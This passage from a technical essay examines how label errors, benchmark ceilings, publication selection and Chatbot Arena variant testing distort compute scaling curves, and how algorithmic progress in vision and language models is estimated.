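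OntoNotes, a much larger entity recognition dataset than CoNLL-2003, has a similar problem. *Annotation Errors and NER* (2024) describes a re-annotation of OntoNotes that changed close to 10% of the sentences.

The slope behind the forecast was also poorly measured. The 2020 line for CoNLL-2003 rests on 13 models and has a slope of 0.02, which is hard to invert reliably. In 2022, using 12 models, Thompson and colleagues estimated that 2% error would need 10^39 FLOP, 13 orders of magnitude less than the earlier estimate. They found that compute grew as 1/error to the power 37.2, with a confidence interval from 20.4 to 200, so halving the error could take from 1.4 million to 10^60 times the compute. They advised readers to treat this result as preliminary.

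### Translation

The translation "error" is almost certainly 100 minus the score on a measure called BLEU. An error of 54.4% corresponds to a BLEU score of 45.6, and in the 2022 version of the study the best English-to-French system has 46.4. The fitted equations agree with this reading. In the 2020 supplement, Thompson and colleagues list BLEU as the outcome and give the exponential form as

1/error = 0.76 + 0.09 × log10(gigaflops)

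At 10^12 gigaflops, their figure for the best existing system, the equation gives an error of 54%.

BLEU scores a machine translation by counting the words and runs of words, usually up to four, that it shares with a human reference translation. It lowers the score of translations that are too short. Suppose the reference is "The committee approved the plan on Tuesday" and a model produces "On Tuesday the panel backed the proposal". The meaning is the same, but only four of the model's seven words match, only one of its six word pairs does, and no run of three words does. A good translation can therefore score badly because its wording differs from the reference.

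Only a translation identical to the reference gets a BLEU score of 100, and according to the supplement, even a human translator may not reach that. An "error" of 10% means a score of 90, which would require a system to match nearly all of the reference translator's word choices and word order. More compute may well improve translations without making them more like the reference. The 2022 version drops the translation target because the systems in the data differed too little in compute to give a reliable slope.

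Question answering has a milder form of the same problem. SQuAD 1.1 tests models on questions about Wikipedia passages, and its strictest measure gives credit only for an answer that exactly matches one given by a person. The 2020 supplement reports human performance on this measure as 82.3%, an error of 17.7%. By 2022 the best model had an error of 9.4%, and Thompson and colleagues projected that 10^29 FLOP would reduce it to 2%. A model with 2% error would match the answer key far more often than people do, partly by predicting where the annotators chose to start and end their answers.

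### How a floor changes the slope

As with loss, leaving the error floor out of the fit makes compute seem to lose its effect. Suppose that 5% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong and that no model can match them. The rest of the error, the reducible part, halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute | Reducible error | Observed error | Apparent power since the previous row |
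|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 25% | – |
| 10 | 10% | 15% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 5% | 10% | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 8.0 |

The apparent power is the logarithm of the factor by which compute increases, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which error falls. From the first row to the second, it is 1 / log10(25/15), or 4.5. The true power is 1 / log10(2), or 3.3, throughout.

A power law fitted to all four observed errors has a power of 5.7 and explains 98% of the variance in log error. It predicts that 1,400 times the compute used by the largest model would reduce the error to 2%, but no amount of compute would reduce it below 5%. The fit also underestimates how fast the model's own mistakes disappear.

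At any point on the curve, the two slopes are related by

apparent slope = true slope × (reducible error / observed error)

This gives a rough correction for entity recognition. Correcting the test labels lowered the best models' error by about 2.5 percentage points, from about 6%. If those 2.5 points are the floor, 58% of the observed error is reducible, and the power of 37.2 becomes about 22. Halving the reducible error would then take about 3 million times the compute, instead of more than 100 billion times. That factor is still very large, so the floor accounts for only part of the shallow slope. The rest may come from the small sample and from noise in the compute figures.

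An analyst can estimate the floor as a third parameter in the equation. With a dozen scattered points, however, a high floor with a steep slope fits about as well as a low floor with a shallow one. Re-annotation gives evidence about the floor that the scores alone cannot provide.

### Wrong labels in ImageNet

ImageNet's labels also contain many mistakes. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate by Northcutt and others that 5.83% of the labels are wrong. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) puts the figure at about 20% for the validation set, the 50,000 images on which researchers usually compare models. In the most thorough count so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabelled the whole validation set and found that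 about 12% of the original labels were wrong. They also found objects from more than one category in a third of the images, although each image has only one original label.

The 12% consists of 1,886 images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories and 4,150 labeled as something that isn't there. The other 43,964 images have a valid label, so a classifier that always named an object in the picture would score at most 87.9% on the original labels. It would actually score less, because 15,279 of those images show several valid objects and it would sometimes name a different one from the original label.

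The best models score higher than this. Google's CoCa set the record of 91.0% in 2022, and the leaderboard site Codesota still ranked it first in April 2026 (*Image classification, ranked*, 2026). Some of the top models' success must therefore come from repeating wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues' results for EVA-02, the best model they tested, allow an estimate of how much. On the 48,114 images that show at least one valid category, EVA-02 matched the original label 91.33% of the time, or 43,943 times. Correct answers on properly labelled images account for at most 42,570 of these matches, so at least about 1,370 must be matches with wrong labels, about a third of the 4,150 wrong labels.

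The models' training explains this pattern. EVA-02 learned from ImageNet's own training images, whose labels came from the same process, and its score rose only from 91.33% to 91.38% with the new labels. General-purpose models that had not specialised in the original labels gained 5 to 6 points. GPT-5.4, for example, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%.

By the same arithmetic, a model that reaches Thompson and colleagues' ImageNet target of 5% error matches 47,500 labels, so it must repeat at least 3,536 of the 6,036 wrong ones, or 59%. At their 1% target, it must repeat at least 92%. With the 5.83% estimate of label errors, these shares fall to 14% and 83%. Under either count, the curve's forecast of 10^33 FLOP for 1% error is mostly a forecast of the compute needed to reproduce labeling mistakes.

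Bad labels don't account for all the remaining error, however. Vasudevan and colleagues examined every apparent mistake a 3-billion-parameter model made on 20,000 validation images, using a key that accepts several answers per image. Of 676 apparent mistakes, a panel of five reviewers decided that 298 were correct, unclear or the fault of the key. Of the other 378, about 40% were major errors, which most people would not make. Better models could still avoid these errors, but they affect less than 1% of the images, so the headline score would rise only slightly.

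Before 2022, error and compute were changing fast enough to halve the ImageNet error about every three and a half years. At that pace, the record error would have fallen from 9% to a little over 4% by April 2026, but it is still 9%. This is partly because of the label errors and partly because the leading developers now compete on other tests, so the flat record does not show that larger vision models have stopped improving.

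### S-shaped curves

Error rates describe scores near a benchmark's ceiling well, but many benchmarks start with models that can answer almost nothing. Scores on these benchmarks usually follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Small models score near zero, or near the guessing rate, which is 25% on a test with four options per question. Scores climb quickly once models are large enough to answer typical questions, and flatten when only the hardest and the faulty questions remain.

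The simplest such curve is the logistic function, which becomes a straight line when one converts scores to log-odds, as Mertens and colleagues did. With their slope of 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, a model that starts at 5% would score 10%, 20%, 36%, 55%, 73%, 86% and 93% after successive tenfold increases. Each increase adds the same amount in log-odds, but the gain in percentage points rises from 5 to 19 and then falls to 7.

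A straight line fitted to raw scores errs differently depending on where the data lie on the curve. A line through 5%, 10% and 20% predicts 35% two steps later, where the curve reaches 55%, while a line through 36%, 55% and 73% predicts 111%, where the curve reaches 93%. If all the models are near the top, the line is almost flat, making it look as if compute no longer matters. A pooled dataset usually contains models from every part of the curve, so the slope of the fitted line depends on how many of them are on the flat ends.

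Log-odds solve this problem only if the highest possible score is 100%. Suppose faulty questions limit a benchmark to 93% and a model scores 90%. Ordinary log-odds with a slope of 0.79 predict 95% after a tenfold increase in compute, which is impossible. Using the true ceiling gives a prediction of 91.6%. Such a ceiling could be one reason Mertens and colleagues found a much smaller slope among larger models than among smaller ones.

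Few benchmarks come with a reliable estimate of their ceiling. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that between 2% and 42% of the questions on each of nine popular benchmarks are invalid, with the highest figure for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the report's chart labels its axis "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that turn out to be bad. The 42% is therefore probably the share of invalid questions among those a screening method had flagged, and the share in the whole benchmark would be lower.

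The flat lower end has caused a separate debate about whether anyone can forecast new abilities. Some researchers described abilities that appear only in very large language models as unpredictable. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) tested this claim on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. The study trained machine-learning models to predict task scores from a model's scale and other details of each experiment, instead of fitting a power law to compute. This approach can use results from similar models and tasks to estimate the shape of the curve, which a line through a few scores near zero cannot do.

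### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam shows how quickly a benchmark can leave the flat lower end. Its makers chose expert-level questions from many disciplines that were hard for AI, so the first scores were low by design. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on the full set in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025). Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

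A straight line through the early scores would have missed nearly all of this rise. Even if the best model of January 2024 would have scored zero, which gives the steepest plausible line, the line rises only 8 points a year and reaches 23% in November 2026. Stanford HAI puts the actual gain at 30 points in a single year.

Fitting the line in log-odds would have helped only a little. The compute of notable models had been growing about 4.1-fold a year, or 13-fold over the 22 months between the two scores. With a slope of 0.79, that growth raises a score from 8% to 17%. Reaching 74.2% through compute alone would have required about 27,000-fold growth. The slope comes from other benchmarks and may be too low for this one, but the gap is too wide for that to be the main explanation. Most of the gain must have come from better methods, including training models to reason at length before answering.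 Some came from a change in test conditions, since Fable 5.2's score is for a model with access to tools.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the benchmark, have also issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. Removing faulty questions raises the ceiling, so scores on the refined set should stay informative for longer. But an analyst who pooled the 68% on the new set with the 74.2% on the old one would mistake a change in the questions for a difference between the models.

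## Network pruning and metric learning: which results get published

A pooled curve depends on the results researchers leave out as well as those they report. The distortion from publishing only some results, called publication selection, can change the curve's slope even if every published score and compute figure is correct.

Four common practices push the fitted slope in different directions. Researchers mostly publish results that beat the previous record. They tune a new method carefully and spend less effort on the older methods they compare it with. They train many versions of a model and report the best one. They also disclose compute only sometimes, which is why Thompson and colleagues had compute figures for only about a quarter of their models.

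| Practice | Effect on the published data | Usual effect on the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing only records | Cheap models appear only if they did unusually well | Too flat |
| Tuning baselines less | Older and cheaper methods score too low | Too steep |
| Reporting the best of many versions | Developers that try more versions score higher | Too steep if they also use more compute |
| Disclosing compute selectively | Models with known compute differ from the rest | Either direction |

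Selection can also start before training, when a lab gives more compute to the methods it trusts most.

### Why a publication bar flattens the slope

Suppose that cheap models score 70 on average and costly ones 76. In both groups the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, and researchers publish only scores of 75 or more. The average published score in each group is

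average + 3 × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), with z = (75 − average) / 3

where z is the distance from the group's average to the bar in standard deviations, φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at that point, and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of the curve beyond it.

| | Cheap models | Costly models |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 70 | 76 |
| z | 1.67 | −0.33 |
| Share published | 4.8% | 63% |
| Published average | 76.2 | 77.8 |
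| Published standard deviation | 1.1 | 2.0 |

Among published models, the true 6-point difference between low-compute and high-compute models appears to be only 1.6 points. A low-compute model needs exceptional luck or an exceptional recipe to reach 75, so the published ones score 6.2 points above their group's average. Most high-compute models reach 75 without either, and the published ones score only 1.8 points above their group's average. Exceptional luck and recipes are therefore more common among the published low-compute models, and omitting these factors creates a negative bias that cancels most of the measured gain from compute.

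If the high-compute models used 100 times as much compute as the low-compute ones, the true slope is 3 points per tenfold increase, and the published slope is about 0.8. The published slope would imply that a gain of 6 points takes more than 50 million times the compute, instead of 100 times. The published scores are also less scattered than the full set, so the fitted line looks precise even though its slope is wrong.

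The flattening depends on both groups having to beat the same record. In practice, records rise over time. If the record was 70 when the low-compute models came out and 76 when the high-compute ones did, the published averages are 72.4 and 78.4, and the 6-point difference is preserved. If the record had risen to 79 by the time of the high-compute models, the published difference is 8.2 points, which is too large. A regression with a year term, however, compares models that faced roughly the same record, so the flattening returns. This may be another reason Thompson and colleagues' slope for ImageNet fell when they added the year.

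The performance a model needs for publication can also depend on how much compute it uses. Low-compute models that fall short of the record still get published if they beat other low-compute models. Whole subfields, including network pruning, work this way.

### Pruning: 81 papers and few comparable results

Pruning removes parameters from a trained network so that it needs less compute to run but stays about as accurate. Papers usually report accuracy against the number of parameters or operations that remain. Together, their results should form something like a scaling curve, although the compute measured is for running the model rather than training it.

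Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) tried to assemble this curve in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* to find out which pruning method gave the best trade-off. They collected 79 papers published since 2010 and two classics from the early 1990s, following comparisons from paper to paper until they found no new papers. They concluded that they could not tell from the published results which method was best.

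The 81 papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs, in 195 combinations. The most common combination, the VGG-16 network on ImageNet, appeared in only 22 papers. Blalock and colleagues plotted results for the four most common combinations, excluding those that used a dataset of handwritten digits that simple models classify almost perfectly. Only 37 of the 81 papers had results to plot. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter compared it with just one.

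In the plots, later methods did not consistently beat earlier ones. Reported changes in accuracy were often much smaller than one percentage point, and only one plotted result had a standard deviation, so most of the differences could be noise.

The compute figures were also inconsistent. Three papers reported that AlexNet needs 371, 724 and 1,500 million operations to process an ImageNet photograph. Some researchers used "pruned" percentages to mean the share of parameters removed, and others used them to mean the share kept. Pooling these figures would cause the same regression dilution that affects the ImageNet estimates, even though anyone can calculate the number of operations from the network's design.

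Blalock and colleagues then pruned more than 800 networks themselves with five simple rules, such as removing the weights closest to zero. Their results show how easily a ranking can reverse. On one network, a rule based on gradients was the most accurate at low compression but fell behind at high compression. Pruning ResNet-18 as a whole gave better accuracy for a given number of parameters, while pruning it layer by layer gave better accuracy for a given number of operations. In one unstable setting, the same rule reached 88% accuracy with one random seed and 61% with another, so a team that reported the best of several seeds could make its method look much better than that of a team that ran only one. Blalock and colleagues stress that they were not reproducing published methods, so their experiments don't measure how much published gains shrink when someone repeats the work.

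Some findings held up despite these problems. Many papers confirmed that pruning can greatly shrink a network with little loss of accuracy. The pooled results also suggested that pruning generally helps less than switching to a better architecture.

### Metric learning: 14 methods under equal tuning

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, which is useful for image search and face verification. Most papers in the field propose a new loss function, the formula that determines during training how far apart two images should be. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retrained networks with 13 loss functions on the field's three standard datasets. They also tested a second version of one loss function, with a special way of choosing training examples.

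"A Metric Learning Reality Check" gave every method the same pretrained network, image processing and batch size (the number of images in each training step). For each method, it tried 50 combinations of settings and trained four models per combination, testing each model on a part of the training classes that the model had not seen. It then trained ten more models with the best combination and reported averages with confidence intervals.

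Many papers had reported improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, from 2006, and close to 50% over the triplet loss, which Musgrave and colleagues also date to 2006. The retrained models show much smaller gains. The scores below are the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

| Dataset | Contrastive loss | Triplet loss | Best newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
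| CUB200 (birds) | 68.1 | 64.2 | 67.7 |
| Cars196 (cars) | 81.8 | 79.1 | 85.5 |
| Stanford Online Products | 73.1 | 72.7 | 76.2 |

On the bird dataset, the contrastive loss scored higher than every method published since. On the other two datasets, the best newer method improved on the contrastive loss by less than 5%, and the largest improvement over the triplet loss was 8%.

Much of the published gain came from bad baselines. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low scores for the two old methods to a 2016 paper that used only a small part of the information in each batch and set the triplet loss's margin to 1, when the best value is usually about 0.1. Later papers copied those scores instead of rerunning the old methods. Some papers also tested their new loss on a newer network than the old losses. Before any metric learning, the newer ResNet50 scored 48.7 on the bird dataset, against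 41.1 for GoogleNet.

The 14 setups used the same network, so the loss functions differed little in compute. A pooled regression would therefore attribute the published gains to algorithmic progress, and its estimate of that progress would be many times too high. If the older methods had also used less compute, the weak baselines would have made the compute slope too steep.

Testing every method with the same settings is not always fair. FastAP, a loss function from 2019, performed among the worst with batches of 32 images, but it caught up with the others on the bird dataset when Musgrave and colleagues raised the batch size to 256. Their results show that the old methods were better than papers claimed, but the results are weaker evidence that no newer method is better at any scale.

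Musgrave and colleagues also criticised the field for using the test set to choose settings and stopping points. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) trained 36,000 model variants to measure the effect of this practice. Tuning on the test set inflated scores on every benchmark, but it rarely changed the ranking when every model was tuned the same way. Inflation that is the same for all models doesn't change the slope of a scaling curve. But a pooled dataset mixes papers that tuned on the test set with papers that didn't, so the inflation can distort the slope.

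### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Weak baselines are still common. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers on graph learning, in which models learn from networks such as citations or molecular bonds. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly lower than it had in an earlier paper. In 38.5% of the cases Ritzert compared, replacing the reported score with that method's best published score closed at least half of the gap to the current record.

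The 67.1% probably overstates how often researchers tune baselines badly. It counts a paper even if only one of its many scores is low. When neither of two results had a standard deviation, Ritzert treated any difference as significant. The best published score for a method is the best of many attempts, so it includes some luck. Rates were lower on benchmarks with an official leaderboard, where researchers can easily look up earlier scores, which suggests that some of the problem comes from researchers not checking them.

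Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, tested 36 deep-learning studies from *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. They asked an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to write a baseline for each task and measured

strength = (baseline − trivial predictor) / (published model − trivial predictor)

where the trivial predictor is a fixed rule or a constant guess. The median strength was 95.5%, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published model. The baselines ran on ordinary processors for at most 30 minutes, with no pretrained weights. In the median study, most of the published model's lead over a trivial guess was therefore available for very little compute.

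The result has limits. Some of the "simple" baselines were small neural networks, and the task documentation gave the AI model the published score for most tasks. All 36 studies had public data, so they may have been done more carefully than average. On six tasks, the baseline recovered less than half of the published gain.

Repeating a compute-heavy method is harder than building a baseline that needs little compute. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) re-ran several published methods for making language models state fewer falsehoods. All but two followed the published trend, but none fully reproduced its published results. FLAME's gain in accuracy held up, but the claim that it preserved helpfulness did not. The re-runs used substitutes for reward models that the original developers never released and for a judge model that was no longer available. The two exceptions,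 FAITH and FactGRPO, were only partly tested. The re-runs included four of FAITH's five training stages and a tenth of FactGRPO's original optimisation. When a re-run uses much less compute than the original, a smaller gain may reflect the reduced compute instead of an exaggerated claim.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

In 2025, a public dispute arose over reporting only the best of many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena. On this leaderboard, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that the leaderboard's paid evaluation service has since reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

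In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how developers used private testing on Chatbot Arena. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 battles and prompted the anonymous models to identify their developers. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for vision models. Google had 10, Amazon had 7, Reka, a small startup, had one, and academic labs had none. Developers could withdraw a variant without publishing its score. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer with 27 variants then released one model, which took second place.

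The best of several noisy ratings is too high on average, even if all the models are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097. They also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

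LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had for xAI or OpenAI. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the simulation drew ratings from a bell curve whose width Singh and colleagues had chosen, and that this width determined the result. LMArena's own simulation estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, and the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in after release.

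A rough calculation supports the operators on this point. For evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating is about 350 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 6 points at 3,000 votes. The best of 50 identical models would beat their average by about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, close to LMArena's 11. At 1,000 votes, the minimum under the leaderboard's policy, the standard error is 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would gain about 22. The two ratings of the identical model differ by only 1.1 standard errors, which is consistent with chance.

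The variants that developers test are not identical, though. The two versions of the larger model differ by 38 points, or about 2.2 standard errors, so part of the difference is probably real. LMArena considers it a benchmark's job to help developers find their best model, which is a good defence of the published rating as a measure of the released model. But the programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply skipped the main problem, that developers could pick the highest score and hide the rest.

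For a scaling curve, real quality differences between variants matter more than noise because new votes don't remove them. Suppose a developer's variants differ in true quality by a standard deviation of 15 points. The best of 27 is then about 30 points above the average, while a developer with one variant can expect the average. If the developers that test the most variants also train the largest models, those 30 points will look like an effect of training compute in a pooled curve. An analyst who knew the number of variants could correct for this, but the leaderboard doesn't list it.

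Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. If they release a model tested this way, its score counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

### Tests from medical research

Medical researchers have the same problem when they combine clinical trials in a meta-analysis, and they often check for missing trials with a funnel plot. The plot shows each trial's estimated treatment effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise trials at the top. If every trial was published, the points form a symmetric upside-down funnel, because the small trials at the bottom scatter widely and evenly on both sides. If researchers didn't publish small trials with disappointing results, one of the bottom corners is empty and the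 average effect is too large. Egger's test checks for this asymmetry by dividing each effect by its standard error and regressing the result on one over the standard error. An intercept far from zero suggests missing trials, although small trials may also differ from large ones for legitimate reasons.

A funnel plot of machine-learning results would need a standard error for each paper's gain over its baseline, but few papers give a usable one. The error from the limited number of test examples is easy to calculate, and is about 0.18 percentage points for a model that scores 80% on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. But it is almost the same for every paper that uses the benchmark, so the points would all be at nearly the same height and would not form a funnel. Papers differ in the uncertainty that comes from training, which depends on the random seed and on how much tuning each method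 received. Measuring it requires training the same model several times. Musgrave and colleagues could do this because their networks were small, but nobody repeats a training run that costs many millions of dollars just to estimate an error bar. When the number of runs behind a score was not available, Ritzert assumed four.

Analysts can also try to correct for the selection. In the example with a bar at 75, someone who knew the bar and the standard deviation could work back from the published average of 76.2 to the true average of 70. But a small error in the published average changes the result a lot. If 100 teams had trained low-compute models, only about five would have published, and the average of five such scores has a standard error of 0.5 points. A published average half a point higher would imply a true average of almost 73.

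One can test for selection without standard errors by counting the published results just above and just below the previous record. Random variation should produce similar numbers on both sides. In the example, 13% of the costly models score between 75 and 76 and 12% between 74 and 75, but none of the second group was published. A sharp drop like this shows that selection took place, but not how much it changed the slope.

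Registration works better because it keeps results from disappearing. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that were not registered before patients enrolled, so others can see which registered trials never reported results. Arena has a similar rule that tests of public models, once started, must run to completion and have their scores published. Singh and colleagues proposed extending the rule to private variants, with a limit of perhaps three per developer at a time. For scaling estimates, developers would have to register each training run in advance, with its planned compute and benchmarks, and then report the scores of the models they decided not to release.

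## Language models from 2012 to 2023: separating compute from better methods

In the fits for images, text and translation, better methods mattered mainly because they distorted the slope on compute. Forecasters also want to measure how fast methods improve, because better methods let a developer do more each year with the same hardware. They usually measure this as the rate of algorithmic progress. Some analysts choose a level of performance and, for each year, find the model that reaches it with the least compute. Others fit a formula that includes both compute and calendar date to pooled published results.

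### The compute needed to match AlexNet

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained well-known image networks from public code and counted the compute each one used to reach AlexNet's performance on ImageNet. AlexNet has a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, meaning the correct label is among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs.

By 2019, the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet did in 2012 to reach the same accuracy. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations per pass. The required compute halved about every 16 months, or fell 1.7-fold each year. Over the same seven years, Moore's law (a doubling of hardware efficiency every two years) would have made hardware 11 times more efficient.

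Small choices change the measured efficiency gain. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through the training data but had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62, and using the shorter run as the baseline reduces the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Many newer networks crossed the accuracy threshold only when their learning rate was suddenly cut. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the learning-rate schedule, measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold, although final accuracy stayed about the same.

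The method also misses whatever made a new ability possible. No system before AlexNet had performed as well, so nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match it. Hernandez and Brown therefore think 44 is probably an underestimate.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected that the compute-equivalent gain depends on the error threshold. Suppose an old recipe and a new one both have 40% error at some level of compute, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the old recipe's error by a tenth and the new recipe's by a fifth. The old recipe then needs 3.4 times as much compute as the new one to reach 36% error, and about 3,000 times as much to reach 20%. The new recipe is a scale-dependent improvement, so its compute-equivalent gain has no single value.

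Erdil and Besiroglu estimated halving times for several thresholds, here in top-1 accuracy.

| Accuracy to match | Halving time | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9-fold |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000-fold |

The estimate changes little for accuracy thresholds up to 80% but rises steeply near the best accuracy of the time, which old methods could hardly reach with any amount of compute. This explains why Hernandez and Brown found no problem when they checked a second threshold, the accuracy of ResNet-50 (about 76% top-1), and got a halving time of 17 months.

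Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula with a year term to published results and estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They attribute the difference from the 16-month estimate partly to AlexNet's low accuracy, but their table gives 7.7 months near that accuracy. Most of the difference must have another cause, such as their use of published results instead of retrained networks.

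### Pooling 231 language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the formula approach to text in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 of the models themselves. All the models had a measured loss on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank, which are standard text collections. For about 231 models, they also knew the publication date, parameter count and amount of training data. The models date from 2012 to 2023 and span eight orders of magnitude in compute.

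The starting point is the formula that Hoffmann and others fitted to the Chinchilla sweep:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to its limited data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the sweep's data points from the colours in a published chart and estimated E at 1.82, α at 0.348 and β at 0.366. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the fitted formula gives a loss of 1.97. The last two terms each contribute only about 0.08 of that.

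Ho and colleagues added time by assuming that better methods work like extra parameters and extra data, and that this bonus grows exponentially with the calendar. With t as the number of years since a reference date, they replaced N with N × e^(at) and D with D × e^(bt). If b is 0.9, a model trained on a billion tokens performs like a model from two years earlier trained on six billion. The formula becomes

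L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−αat) + (B/D^β) × e^(−βbt)

The fit estimates the exponents α and β and the year coefficients αa and βb. Dividing each year coefficient by its exponent gives the growth rates a and b. For data, the year coefficient is 0.036 and the exponent is 0.040, so b = 0.90. For parameters, they are 0.004 and 0.068, so a = 0.06. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates are added, giving 0.96 a year. Effective compute grows by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.7 months.

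The published estimate is 8.4 months, or 2.7-fold a year, which later work rounds to 3. It is the median over repeated fits to resampled data, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Neither year coefficient differs significantly from zero on its own. In the resampled fits, one is high when the other is low, so only their combined effect is reasonably stable.

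Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Their preferred version has no floor (E = 0), because the data gave no reliable estimate of it. It explains about 91% of the variation among the left-out models, but two other checks show how fragile the estimate is:

- The main analysis measures data by the size of the training set. Counting repeated passes as well, and dropping the models whose number of passes was unknown, gives a halving time of 3.5 months. Assuming a single pass for those models gives 9.1 months.
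- Without Transformers, the halving time is 8.8 months, but the interval is so wide that the data are also compatible with methods getting worse.

The fixed-threshold method applied to the same data gives halving times of 14.9 months for matching Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher, so the estimate depends on the threshold for language models too.

Ho and colleagues also extended the trend over 2014 to 2023 and concluded that better methods improved performance as much as about 22,000 times more compute would have. This matches a halving time of 7.8 months, the median of their ten best formulas, over a little more than nine years. Their preferred formula has a halving time of 8.4 months, which gives a factor of about 11,000 over the same span. They caution that no model in their data matched an older one's performance while using even 10,000 times less compute.

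Actual compute grew about a million-fold, so it accounts for most of the growth in effective compute. Shapley values divide the improvement in loss between scaling and better methods by replacing the old model's inputs with the new model's one at a time and averaging each input's contribution over every possible order. Between a 2016 recurrent network and GPT-3, scaling accounts for 89% of the improvement and better methods for 11%. Across all the comparisons, scaling's share ranges from 60% to 95%.

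This split depends on whether the fit can separate the effects of compute and time. Ho and colleagues warn that this is hard because developers have usually introduced better algorithms and larger models together. The year term also captures anything else that changed over time. By their rough calculation, the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts (the amount of preceding text a model can use) may have been 10–60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress.

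Anson Ho reported in a 2026 newsletter essay for Epoch AI that a later reanalysis with updated data kept the central estimate at a factor of 3 per year but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64. Over nine years, the lower bound compounds to a factor of 38 and the upper bound to about 10^16.

### When labs choose compute after seeing their methods

More data would reduce this kind of uncertainty but not a bias. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) pointed out that the formula assumes every lab has equally good methods at any given date. Some labs are ahead of others, and a lab decides how large a model to train after seeing how well its methods work in smaller experiments. The unobserved quality of a lab's methods can therefore be correlated with scale even among models from the same year.

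The note simplifies the formula to show the effect. It assumes that the model is very large and the floor is zero, so that only the data term remains. It also adds a quantity u for how much better or worse a lab's methods are than the trend for the year. Write r for the true rate of progress (the b of the earlier formula):

L = B × (D × e^(rt + u))^(−β)

Taking natural logarithms gives

log L = log B − β log D − βr t − βu

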